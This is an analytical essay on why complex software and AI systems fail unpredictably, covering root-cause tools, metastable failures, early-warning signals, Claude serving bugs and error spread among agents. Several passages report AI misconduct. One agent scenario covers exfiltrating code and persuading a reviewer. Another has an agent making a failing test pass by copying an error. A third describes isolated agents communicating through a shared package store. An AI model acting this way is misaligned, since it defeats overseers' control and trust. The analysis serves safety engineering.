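The microservice results are good because researchers injected faults such as processor overload, which push the faulty program's own measurements far above normal. This often doesn't happen in physical systems. If a valve stays shut when it should open, its own signal may not change, while the water level in a distant tank drifts. In 53 of 98 cases across the three physical systems, the true cause was not among the 15 signals that deviated most. In 43 of those 53, the signal from the true cause had not risen.

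The language model in the table chose from a list of up to 15 suspects, which a program compiled using the timing of changes and sudden switches as well as the size of deviations. Muhammad and colleagues also made sure the true cause was on the list and gave the model a description of the system. With this help, it ranked the true cause first in 27% to 44% of the cases from physical systems. The model was gpt-oss-120b, so a stronger one might do better, and 14 cases are too few for a precise percentage.

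These tests assume that the data cover the period when the cause was visible. For water treatment, a five-minute error in the detection time reduced the share of true causes on the list by 17 to 22 percentage points. A metastable failure could violate the assumption completely. At 4 a.m. during the October 2025 AWS outage, DynamoDB's address had been correct for an hour and a half, and the problem was now in the lease manager. A program that identified the lease manager would have missed the timing bug that triggered the outage, but it would have shown the engineers where to intervene.

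Naming one cause is also enough in these tests. When several causes produced a fault, Muhammad and colleagues count the fault as solved if the program ranks any one of them first. A high score therefore can't be evidence against premise 3, which holds that most serious failures come from combinations.

Other programs work from written incident reports. For CloudIR-Bench, Tran and colleagues summarised what customers had experienced, removed any sentences that revealed the cause, and asked language models to identify it. They checked 375 of the answers by hand, covering 125 incidents and three models. Only 99 (26%) were correct, and seven of those matched the published cause precisely. The rest were mostly too vague.

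Automatic scoring can hide this weakness. In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer prevented Google Cloud customers from attaching files to support requests. One model's answer gave the wrong cause, a problem with "the backend service, API, or database", but scored well because it repeated the description of the symptoms.

However, the models had little information. An engineer who knew only that file uploads had stopped working couldn't have identified the configuration change either. The three models whose answers Tran and colleagues checked by hand, including GPT-4.1, are also well behind the best now available. The published causes include only what each company's engineers chose to disclose, so a model could give a true cause and still receive no credit.

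### Applying these methods to AI systems

Developers of the most advanced AI models have published safety frameworks that describe how they identify risks. Mylius notes that these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. To show what STPA could add, Mylius applied it to a published plan for safely using an AI agent to help with research inside an AI company. The plan was meant to stop the agent, whose trustworthiness was unknown, from sending confidential code outside the company.

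Mylius identified six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one of each through the whole procedure. The resulting scenarios combined technical, human and organisational causes. In one, staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay shutting the agent down because of competitive pressure, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. This requires both a way for the agent to influence the reviewer and a reviewer who is susceptible, so an analyst who examined only the software or only the staff could miss it.

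Mylius demonstrates the method but does not compare it with others, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The original plan was a sketch that was not presented as complete. Nobody knows how many of the scenarios are likely.

Cost is a more serious objection for AI developers than for aircraft makers, because AI products change every few months. Mylius replies that a company can start with the losses it most wants to avoid, and can reuse much of a control structure when it replaces a model. Language models could also reduce the cost by doing some of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined questions. However, a model might miss the same dangers in its analysis that it misses in its work.

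Kroll and colleagues make a broader case for this kind of analysis. They argue that high scores on accuracy, fairness or safety tests describe a component and can't establish that the system around it is safe. In one of their examples, a model helped American health-care providers decide which patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and it could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

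The example supports premise 4, because testing the model against its own target would not have revealed the problem. However, the flaw was in one design decision, and a reviewer who asked whether cost was a good measure of illness could have found it without studying the whole health-care system. Kroll and colleagues also argue that the risks behind many famous disasters were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. In such cases, a better method of finding hazards would have made little difference. They criticise AI developers for adopting safety practices without checking that these lead to safer outcomes, and a company that adopted STPA on the present evidence could be criticised for the same reason.

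AI agents also make the analysis harder in practice, because an analyst has to list the control actions before asking how each could be unsafe. The agent in the example can change only the number of servers, so the list is short. If it could edit any configuration file, it might also change how the monitoring system calculates the load or which proposals need the engineer's approval. The analyst would have to examine each such change as a separate control action and would probably miss some. The company can make the analysis manageable by restricting what the agent can change, which also makes the website safer even if no one completes the analysis.

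## What can be predicted before a failure

Premise 4 is that inspecting the parts one by one predicts little. Premise 5 is that AI failures will be hard to predict "in the same way", which requires the stronger claim that serious failures are hard to predict by any method. Whether that claim is true depends on what engineers are trying to predict. They can often find out whether a system is vulnerable, but they are much worse at predicting when it will fail and how much harm the failure will do.

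### Whether a system is vulnerable

Isaacs and colleagues developed tools for finding the settings at which a service could suffer a metastable failure. Testing the real service under every combination of settings and load would take too long, so they start with a fast, crude model and check its most worrying predictions with slower, more realistic tools.

| Tool | What it represents | Time needed |
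|---|---|---|
| Queueing model | The number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be resent | Seconds |
| Simulation | Each request, time limit and retry | Minutes |
| Emulation | Real servers and network software, with a pause in place of the service's actual work | Hours |
| Stress test | The service itself | Hours or more |

In one example, a server can answer 10 requests a second and its queue holds up to 150. Clients normally send 5 requests a second, wait five seconds for each answer and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the clients sent 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then went back to 5. The server did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes, although it had twice the capacity it needed for the normal load. With a queue limit of 35, it recovered.

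A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so answers arrive after the clients have given up. With five retries, each request can turn into six, so the clients can send up to 30 requests a second and keep the queue full. A queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds to clear. The server turns requests away during the surge, but it answers most of those it accepts before the clients give up.

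An engineer learns from the model roughly where the boundary lies. With a queue limit of 150, the boundary was at about 40 queued requests with at least 30 more waiting to be resent. Below that, the queue tends to empty, and above it the service tends to get stuck. The engineer can then set an alarm below the boundary, try a different queue limit, or estimate how much traffic to turn away after a collapse. The tools also produce one combination of settings and load that should make the real service fail, which the engineer can try in an ordinary stress test. Isaacs and colleagues write that the models have little practical value to the people who run a service until such a test confirms them.

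The queueing model becomes less accurate as retries multiply. Even the more realistic tools disagreed somewhat. The share of retries after the surge was 20% higher in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. They had simulated at most three services that depend on one another. A model also leaves out any loop its designers did not think of, such as the one involving the overheated processor.

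Haeberlen's *Modeling Metastability* (2025) outlines a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) reports that calculated recovery times rise rapidly as a system's settings approach the metastable region.

This work suggests that failures from interactions can in principle be predicted, because the queue limit, time limit and number of retries are all known before anything goes wrong. But the tools can only predict a failure in a service that someone has modeled. AWS was already applying them to some of its services when the paper appeared in May 2025, and EC2's lease manager still collapsed that October.

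### When it will fail

Steady degradation is fairly easy to extrapolate, as the leaking server and the Patriot's clock showed. Researchers have looked for warning signs of abrupt failure in how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances.

In the earlier retry example, the server could answer 35 requests a step and received 30, so a backlog of 100 took 20 steps to clear. If it had received 34 a step, the same backlog would have taken 100 steps. Many systems also recover more slowly as they approach a threshold, which researchers call critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the theory and the evidence from ecosystems, the climate, epilepsy and financial markets.

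Suppose that a system's deviation from its normal state is always a fraction *p* of the previous deviation plus some new random noise. If the noise has variance σ², the variance *V* of the deviations settles at the level where *V* = *p*²*V* + σ², which gives

*V* = σ²/(1 − *p*²).

| Fraction *p* that remains after each step | Steps until half of a disturbance has faded | Variance compared with that of the noise |
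|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 times |

As the system approaches its threshold, *p* approaches 1. Old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive, so the measurements vary more and each resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). In a simulation of a harvested population by Scheffer and colleagues, heavier harvesting raised the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation almost sixfold. Operators could watch for these signals without understanding how the system works.

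A sudden shock gives no such warning. If *p* stays at 0.5 all year and a configuration change brings the system down at noon, the variance at 11:59 is still 1.3 times that of the noise. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the signals miss rare extreme events and fast, permanent changes in outside conditions. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) says that transitions caused purely by chance may never be detectable in advance. This seriously limits the signals' usefulness for software, because the load spikes and engineers' errors that start many metastable failures are often sudden.

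A system may gradually approach metastable failure without recovering any more slowly from small disturbances. In the retry example, the tipping point is a queue of 280 requests if clients wait eight steps before resending, and 140 if they wait four. A backlog of 100 clears in 20 steps either way. An engineer who shortened the wait to four steps would halve the backlog needed to cause collapse, but operators would see no change in how quickly small backlogs cleared.

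The signals also appear in systems that are in no danger. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) used three data sets to estimate how often this happens. They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold. They then generated 500 series from each model and checked how well different methods could distinguish the stable systems from those approaching a threshold.

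| Data set | Approaching crashes detected by rising variance, with 5% false alarms | False alarms from rising variance, if it must detect 90% of crashes | Approaching crashes detected by fitting the models, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5% | 81% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 5% | 93% | 100% |

Rising variance did about as well as chance for the water fleas and the ice core. Fitting the models worked much better, but the test data came from the same equations, which favours this method.

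Early successes with these signals may partly reflect how researchers chose their cases. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes, all of which followed a rise in autocorrelation. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in constant conditions and examined 266 that collapsed by chance. Many of these showed rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand, because a chance collapse follows an unlucky run of steps in one direction. Someone who studied only the collapses would conclude that the signals had detected a deteriorating environment. Studies of drift that include only organisations with accidents have a similar weakness.

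### Testing the signals on software

Dabrowski and Mills, in *Evaluating Predictors of Congestion Collapse in Communication Networks*, tested these signals on 218 simulated routers, the machines that forward data through a network. They compared them with a simple alarm that goes off when waiting data fills a quarter of the buffer space that is normally empty. They counted a router as overloaded when its buffer was 70% full. These are the results from their most realistic network:

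| Warning signal | Routers with a false alarm under steady load | Average warning time under rising load | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High autocorrelation | 99.5% | 10.7 minutes | 46% |
| High variance | 36% | 10.5 minutes | 75% |
| Queue above a fixed length | 0% | 7.7 minutes | 99% |

Autocorrelation gave false alarms under steady load because normal traffic arrives in long streams, so successive queue lengths were almost the same even without congestion. Also requiring the queue to be unusually long removed these false alarms but shortened the warning time.

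The test was easier than real operation in two ways. The load rose steadily for 50 minutes, but real surges can be sudden. Dabrowski and Mills also averaged ten simulation runs before applying the alarms, which removed much of the random variation found in a real router.

The fixed threshold worked well because the engineers knew how much data each buffer could hold. For a service that resends requests, the dangerous queue length is less obvious, but a model like the one Isaacs and colleagues use can estimate it. So knowing where a system is vulnerable can also help operators predict when it will fail.

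*Early detection of tipping points in Software Engineering*, a master's thesis by Jungstedt and Borovac (2026), looked for the same signals in software projects rather than running programs. It examined ten projects in the period before a core developer left. The variance of weekly code changes tended to rise in four projects and fall in six, while autocorrelation rose in five and fell in five, which is about what chance would produce.

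The signals may work better in machines with simpler dynamics. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) uses autocorrelation to monitor drones for loss of control. But *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (2026) warns that engineers have little guidance on setting up such indicators, and that a poor setup can hide an approaching transition. Results outdoors have also been discouraging. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) found no consistent slowing down before roads iced over, and *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about honey bee colony collapse.

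### How often an alarm is right

Cloud companies also use alarms that don't depend on critical slowing down. *Outage-Watch* (2023) describes a program that estimates how likely measures of service quality are to cross a limit. In use on a cloud system, it caught every outage and detected them 20 to 60 minutes sooner. The program's value also depends on how many of its warnings are false, since an alarm that went off every day would catch every outage too.

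Even a very accurate alarm will usually be wrong if the failure it predicts is rare. Suppose a service fails on one day in 1,000. An alarm goes off before 99% of the failures and on 1% of the days without one. In 100,000 days, the results would be:

| | Days | Days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 99 |
| No failure | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be ten times lower, at about 0.1%.

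Knowing when the system is vulnerable also increases the share of warnings that are right. Suppose all failures happen on the busiest 5% of days, when the load is high enough for a metastable failure. The chance of a failure on each of those days is one in 50. If operators switch the alarm on only on those days, and its error rates stay the same, about two-thirds of its warnings will be right.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if responding to it causes little disruption. In the first example, operators receive about 11 alarms for every failure they catch. If they turn away some traffic for ten minutes after each alarm, they reduce the service for less than two hours per failure caught. Metastable outages most often last four to ten hours, so the response is worthwhile if it prevents them. However, operators may ignore an alarm that follows ten false ones.

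### How bad it will be

The size of a failure is harder to predict because losses may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but make up much of the total. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a value above *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the smallest possible value and a lower *a* means a heavier tail. Dabrowski and Mills used this distribution with *a* = 1.5 for the sizes of data transfers in their simulated network because internet traffic is often heavy-tailed.

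Suppose a company's outage lengths follow the same distribution, with a minimum of 20 minutes and therefore an average of one hour. The table compares this distribution with an exponential distribution that has the same average but a much thinner tail.

| Length of outage | Probability with a heavy tail | Probability with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 hour | 19% | 37% |
| More than 3 hours | 3.7% | 5.0% |
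| More than 10 hours | 1 in 164 | 1 in 22,000 |
| More than 30 hours | 1 in 850 | 1 in 10 trillion |

If outage lengths have the heavy tail, a company that has had 20 outages has an 89% chance of never having had one longer than ten hours, so it would learn little from its records about how likely a 30-hour outage was.

Past averages can mislead even more when the tail is heavier. With *a* = 1.1 and the same true average of one hour, only one outage in 176 lasts more than ten hours, but these outages account for 62% of all downtime. If a company has not yet had one, its recorded outages can be expected to average about 23 minutes, well under half the true average.

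Outages in the studies described earlier lasted from minutes to days. Those samples are too small to establish how common very long outages are, but metastable failures give a reason to expect some, since they can continue until engineers work out how to break the feedback loop. The harm also depends on who is using the service at the time, which a model of the software does not include.

Engineers can limit the damage from a failure without predicting it. If a company divides its customers evenly among 20 separate copies of a service, a failure that stays within one copy affects only 5% of customers. The company also has to update the copies one at a time, because a faulty update sent to all of them at once would affect everyone.

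### What a clean record can rule out

If catastrophic failures are rare, most tests and operating records will contain none. Suppose trials are independent and each has probability *r* of failure. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

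A run of 1,000 days without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about three in 1,000 days, or roughly one a year. To show that a service fails less than once a century, a company would need about 300 years of operation without a failure. It could instead run 300 copies for a year, but the copies would share faults, so their results would not be independent. The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster ruled out only risks above about one in eight per flight. The same limit applies to any repeated test, including prompts given to an AI model.

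The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The database that Huang and colleagues tested recovered from a nine-second slowdown but not from a ten-second one. If engineers repeated the nine-second test 3,000 times without a failure, they could put the failure rate for such slowdowns below one in 1,000. They would still have no evidence about a ten-second slowdown unless they also tested one or had a model that covered it.

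## Whether AI systems degrade and interact in the same way

Premise 5 is that AI systems share the features that make complex software fail unpredictably, including unnoticed degradation (premise 1) and nonlinear interaction (premise 2). Whether AI systems have these two features depends on what "AI system" means, since the term covers at least four things.

| Level | What it consists of | What can change during use |
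|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, the billions of numbers that training produces | Nothing, until the developer replaces the model |
| Serving software | The programs and machines that receive requests, run the model and return its answers | Code, settings and load |
| Running agent | A model working through a task, with its instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes | The conversation and notes grow and may contain errors |
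| Group of agents | Several agents that read one another's messages or change the same files | Messages and shared files |

### Models do not wear out

Given the same text, a model with fixed weights calculates essentially the same probabilities for the next word after a year as on its first day. It can't age the way a program with a memory leak does. Its answers still vary because the software usually picks each word partly at random, but this variation doesn't grow with time.

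A model can become outdated, which is closer to what Parnas meant by ageing. If a programming library changes after training, the model may keep recommending commands that no longer work. Restarting the system doesn't fix this, but the developer can add new documentation to the prompt (the text the model receives) or train a new model.

Parts of a prompt may also interact. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, to keep text between actions under 25 words and final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the instruction lowered the scores of two models by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after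 adding it.

Anthropic writes that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. That would be an interaction, but removing the instruction alone shows only its effect when the other changes are present. To test whether two changes interact, engineers would need scores for all four combinations of them. If a model scored 80 with neither change, 79 with either one alone and 75 with both, the two together would lower the score by five points, although their separate effects add up to two.

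### Three bugs that made Claude worse

Users often cannot tell whether a model has become worse or the software around it has. In August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the serving software.

| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Engineers began to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
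| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Wrong setting on Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors | 2 September |
| Latent compiler bug | 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September |

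The first bug initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they shared load among servers, which misrouted more ordinary requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests, 20 times the original share. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted.

Some users suffered much more than others because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users send ten requests each and 0.8% of the requests go to the wrong server, where they get bad answers. If the system routed each request independently, about 77 users would get a bad answer, and nearly all would get only one. If it sent all of a user's requests to the same server, eight users would get ten bad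 answers each.

The bug in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software on TPUs occasionally discarded the most probable word, and they added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and so could produce different results for which word was most probable. On 26 August they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, which made a fast method for finding the most probable words sometimes return completely wrong results.

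This resembles Skeel's account of the Patriot, in which a more accurate time conversion made an old rounding error dangerous. In both cases, a correction removed something that had kept another fault harmless. The fault in Claude's software was also hard to reproduce, because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. They did not hide one another, but they made users' reports seem contradictory. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so Avižienis and colleagues' warning about silent compensation applies to models too. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

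Anthropic adds that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. As a rough illustration, suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a bug halves that rate for the requests it affects. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.32 points. On a 500-question test, chance typically moves the score by 1.8 points, and engineers would need more than 60,000 questions to detect the drop reliably. If the bug affects 16% of requests, the score falls by 6.4 points. A 500-question test would probably reveal that drop, but only if its requests were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic later planned to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

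This was a gray failure, since users noticed a problem that monitoring missed. It was not software ageing, because each bug started or got worse when engineers changed something, and a restart would not have fixed it. Two of the three bugs fit premise 2. The load-balancing change was routine and would have been harmless without the routing bug, and the fault in the fast method had done no visible damage until the workaround was removed. The wrong setting alone seems to have caused the second bug.

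### What usually goes wrong in serving software

One company's account of its own bugs doesn't show what is typical. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 serious incidents that occurred in Microsoft's service between April and June 2025.

| Category | Share of the 156 incidents | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| The software that runs the model | 60% | Requests timed out (40% of this category) |
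| Infrastructure | 20% | Engineers had misconfigured a deployment template (26%) |
| Model configuration | 16% | Headers, which carry information about a request, were wrong or missing (81%) |
| Operations | 4% | Something went wrong during a rollout (33%) |

Memory leaks, the standard example of software ageing, accounted for about 1% of the largest category, or roughly one incident. Another 29% involved exhausted resources, but heavy load can also exhaust a healthy program's resources, so this figure doesn't measure ageing.

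The study recorded only one cause for each incident, but it does describe some interactions. In one, long requests timed out at the front of the service even though the servers behind it eventually produced good answers and neither part was broken. Engineers began sending answers in pieces as the model produced them, which kept connections active. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

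In 48% of the incidents, engineers took no action or only watched, because the problem was temporary or corrected itself. So an overloaded service often recovers, like the stable systems Huang and colleagues describe. About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint (an address customers use to reach a model), so most failures did not spread.

The service may be less predictable than the sample suggests, for two reasons. First, Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and Ranganathan and colleagues included only grades 2 and 2.5. This leaves out any incidents graded 0 or 1, which are the most likely to have spread. Second, all 156 incidents produced an error code. A server that returns a fluent but worse answer, as Claude's did, normally reports success, so the study can't measure how often that happens.

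### How errors build up during a long task

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. If each step succeeds with probability 99%, if errors are independent and if any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With 99.9% success per step, the chance rises to about 90%. A small improvement or decline in a model can therefore greatly change its chance of completing a long task.

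Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, and on the tenth has a 10% chance of failing at each step. The average is still 1% per step, but the agent now completes 90% of the tasks, because it finishes all the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. Retrying a hard task does little good if the agent fails at the same step every time, but it helps with errors that vary between attempts. The share of all errors that vary in this way is the model's error-incoherence.

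Agents can also correct their own errors. Repairing half of them before they do damage raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and repairing 90% raises it to about 90%.

Xing and Lin (2025) argue in *Looking Forward* that a small early mistake can accumulate over a long task without the user noticing. They offer no measurements, but a simple calculation shows how much this depends on whether the agent corrects its mistakes. Suppose an agent working from correct notes has a 1% chance at each step of writing down something false. If it never corrects its notes, they have a 63% chance of containing an error after 100 steps, and this chance approaches 100% as the task goes on. If the agent has a 10% chance per step of finding and removing the error, the probability that its notes are wrong levels off at about 9%. An agent that checks its notes regularly therefore doesn't have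 to get steadily worse. But correcting the notes doesn't help if the agent has already acted on the error in a way that can't be reversed, such as by deleting the only copy of a file.

Everything then depends on how well agents check their work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* examined this in AI agents that investigate software incidents.

| Model | Failed runs in which the agent wrongly approved a result | Successful runs in which it did so |
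|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that submits a wrong answer has usually approved it first. The last column is more informative because it shows that agents often approved something false and still succeeded, so one bad check does not always cause a task to fail.

The Claude Code update also describes a bug that deleted an agent's record of its own reasoning. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a change to save time when users returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but the bug made it do so again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

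The model stayed the same throughout, and Anthropic found no fault in the software that runs it. The bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Engineers took more than a week to find it, partly because an unrelated change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning hid it in most of their sessions. They fixed it on 10 April. They later gave the faulty code to an automated reviewer with access to the related code, which found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on the older Opus 4.6, so closer inspection could have caught it.

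This incident shows that an agent can degrade during a session while its model stays the same, but the cause was an ordinary programming error. To find out whether agents also degrade without such an error, researchers could give an agent the same task at the start of a session and after several hours of other work, then clear its notes and try again. If its performance dropped and then recovered, the agent would have aged in much the same sense as a server that leaks memory, and a planned restart would help. Unlike restarting a server, though, restarting the agent would delete its accurate notes along with the false ones.

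### When agents pass on each other's mistakes

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why groups of AI agents fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their collection contains 1,642 records of agents working in seven software frameworks, and they sorted the failures into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 42% of the failures in a smaller set of just over 200 records to how designers specified the task and the agents' roles, 37% to poor coordination between agents, and 21% to problems in checking the result. These percentages are provisional, since *Maat* (2026) notes that they changed between revisions.

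On these figures, coordination accounts for a large minority of failures. Many of the others resemble ordinary design mistakes, which engineers can look for one agent at a time. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), still conclude that better models will not be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and consensus, which protect a group only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

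Separating the agents changes which failures occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep private records. Some of Cemri and colleagues' failure types, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot arise among these agents, but new ones can. For example, an agent may not discover that another has the ability it needs, or may discover this only if it words its request in a certain way.

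In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how one error spreads between agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of six frameworks, every agent eventually did, and in the sixth, an average of 89% did. The groups had only three or four agents, but some included a reviewer that did not stop the error.

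How an error spread depended on how the agents were arranged. In a chain, it advanced one agent at a time. When all agents read the same conversation, it had reached every agent by the third message. In two frameworks, a central agent assigned work to the others. An error that began with the central agent reached the whole group, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

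Because agents are supposed to follow their instructions, these results apply more to errors that carry authority than to casual mistakes. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it affected the final result in 12% of tasks or fewer in almost every setting, but in 47% of tasks in one setting that used strict logic and calculation problems.

Xie and colleagues also offer a formula for the spread. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* relies on the error, β the chance that one agent's message passes it to a reader, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. In the next round, the probability is

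(1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)(1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)),

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent keeps an error it already had, and the second is the chance that it picks one up.

If five agents all read one another's messages, a rare error at first spreads when 4β is greater than δ. With δ at 20%, the tipping point is β = 5%. At 4%, the error dies out. At 6%, it settles at a level where about 15% of agents rely on it at any time. The interaction is nonlinear in the sense of premise 2, because a small change in how readily agents believe one another decides whether the error lasts. (The formula describes averages, and in a group of five an error could also disappear by chance.)

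The evidence for the formula is limited. The researchers fitted β and δ to groups of five agents over five rounds, which gave them only four points for each fit, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit that few fairly easily. In most of these fits, the "error" was a random codeword that agents repeated, which is different from believing a false claim. The general tipping-point rule, which Xie and colleagues themselves call a heuristic, also fails for one-way chains. It compares δ with β multiplied by a number that measures how strongly messages circulate, and in a chain that number is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent. The rule therefore predicts no growth, but the planted notice reached 89% to 100% of agents in the two chain-like frameworks.

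Their safeguard, which has more practical value, is a program that splits each message into separate claims, checks them and returns false ones to the sender. In tests with planted falsehoods, it kept them out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how strictly it checked. When it could check messages but not block them, the figure was 3%, about the same as with no safeguard. The strictest version used 4.5 times as much text processing per successful task as asking agents to check their own work.

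### Faults that could move between code changes

Agents can also affect one another through the files they edit. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, gives a hypothetical example. A company's billing period should include its last day, but one agent's change mistakenly leaves that day out. A second agent, working on the same file, writes a function that counts the days in the period, and its test fails because of the first agent's change. The second agent makes the test pass by leaving out the last day too. If engineers then reverse the first change, the error remains in the second, just as a metastable failure continues after its trigger is removed.

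Russo looked for opportunities for coding agents to influence one another through shared files, using public records of 33,105 changes the agents made in 2,731 code repositories. Two changes counted as overlapping if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. There were 42,600 overlapping pairs, while the agents left 4,674 comments on changes by others, so shared files offered about nine times as many opportunities for influence as comments did.

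The model treats a fault like an infection. Let *q* be the chance that it crosses from one change to an overlapping one, and let *k* be the number of overlaps a change has. A fault arriving at a change along one overlap finds on average

κ = (mean of *k*² − mean of *k*) / mean of *k*

further overlaps to cross. It can keep spreading if *q*κ is greater than 1.

A few heavily connected changes can raise κ sharply. If ten changes form a ring, each overlapping with two neighbours, the mean of *k* is 2 and κ is 1, so a fault can never keep spreading. If one large change overlaps with nine others that don't overlap with each other, the mean falls to 1.8 but κ rises to 4. In a large random network where one change in ten has nine overlaps and the rest have one, a fault would keep spreading if it crossed more than a quarter of the overlaps.

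Most repositories in Russo's sample were safe by this measure, and in 1,972 of them no changes overlapped. However, 13 repositories contained 42.5% of all the changes, and in those a fault could keep spreading even if it crossed fewer than one in 20 overlaps. One company's coding agent wrote almost all the changes in those 13, so the finding may reflect how people use that product.

Nobody knows whether faults cross that often. Russo tried to measure *q* by replaying 20 overlapping pairs with a planted fault, but none produced a valid trial because a recorded change can't react to a fault as a working agent would. The calculation also adds up overlaps over seven months. One repository received 8,911 changes in that time, but no repository had more than 139 open at once. In the repository with the most overlap, 96% of the overlap involved documentation and files for automated testing, which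 may pass on fewer faults than program code.

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| An outdated instruction reaches every agent in most small groups (Xie and colleagues) | Measured in six frameworks |
| An error spreads further from a central agent than from a worker (Xie and colleagues) | Measured in two frameworks |
| An error grows when transmission outweighs correction (Xie and colleagues) | Modelled, with numbers fitted to the same experiments |
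| Overlapping changes are concentrated in a few repositories (Russo) | Measured |
| A fault would keep spreading in those repositories (Russo) | Modelled, and true only if *q* is high enough |

### Perrow's scheme applied to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) and Bianchi and colleagues (2023) applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. Bianchi and colleagues expected algorithms to interact directly with one another as their use spread, which would make AI systems tightly coupled as well as complex.

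Later evidence supports them on complexity. Xing and Lin divide an AI system into 11 layers, from chips to agents, and argue that faults can move between layers in either direction, most easily upwards. The compiler bug at Anthropic moved upwards, from a chip's arithmetic to the words of an answer. Agents can also create connections that designers never planned. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages.

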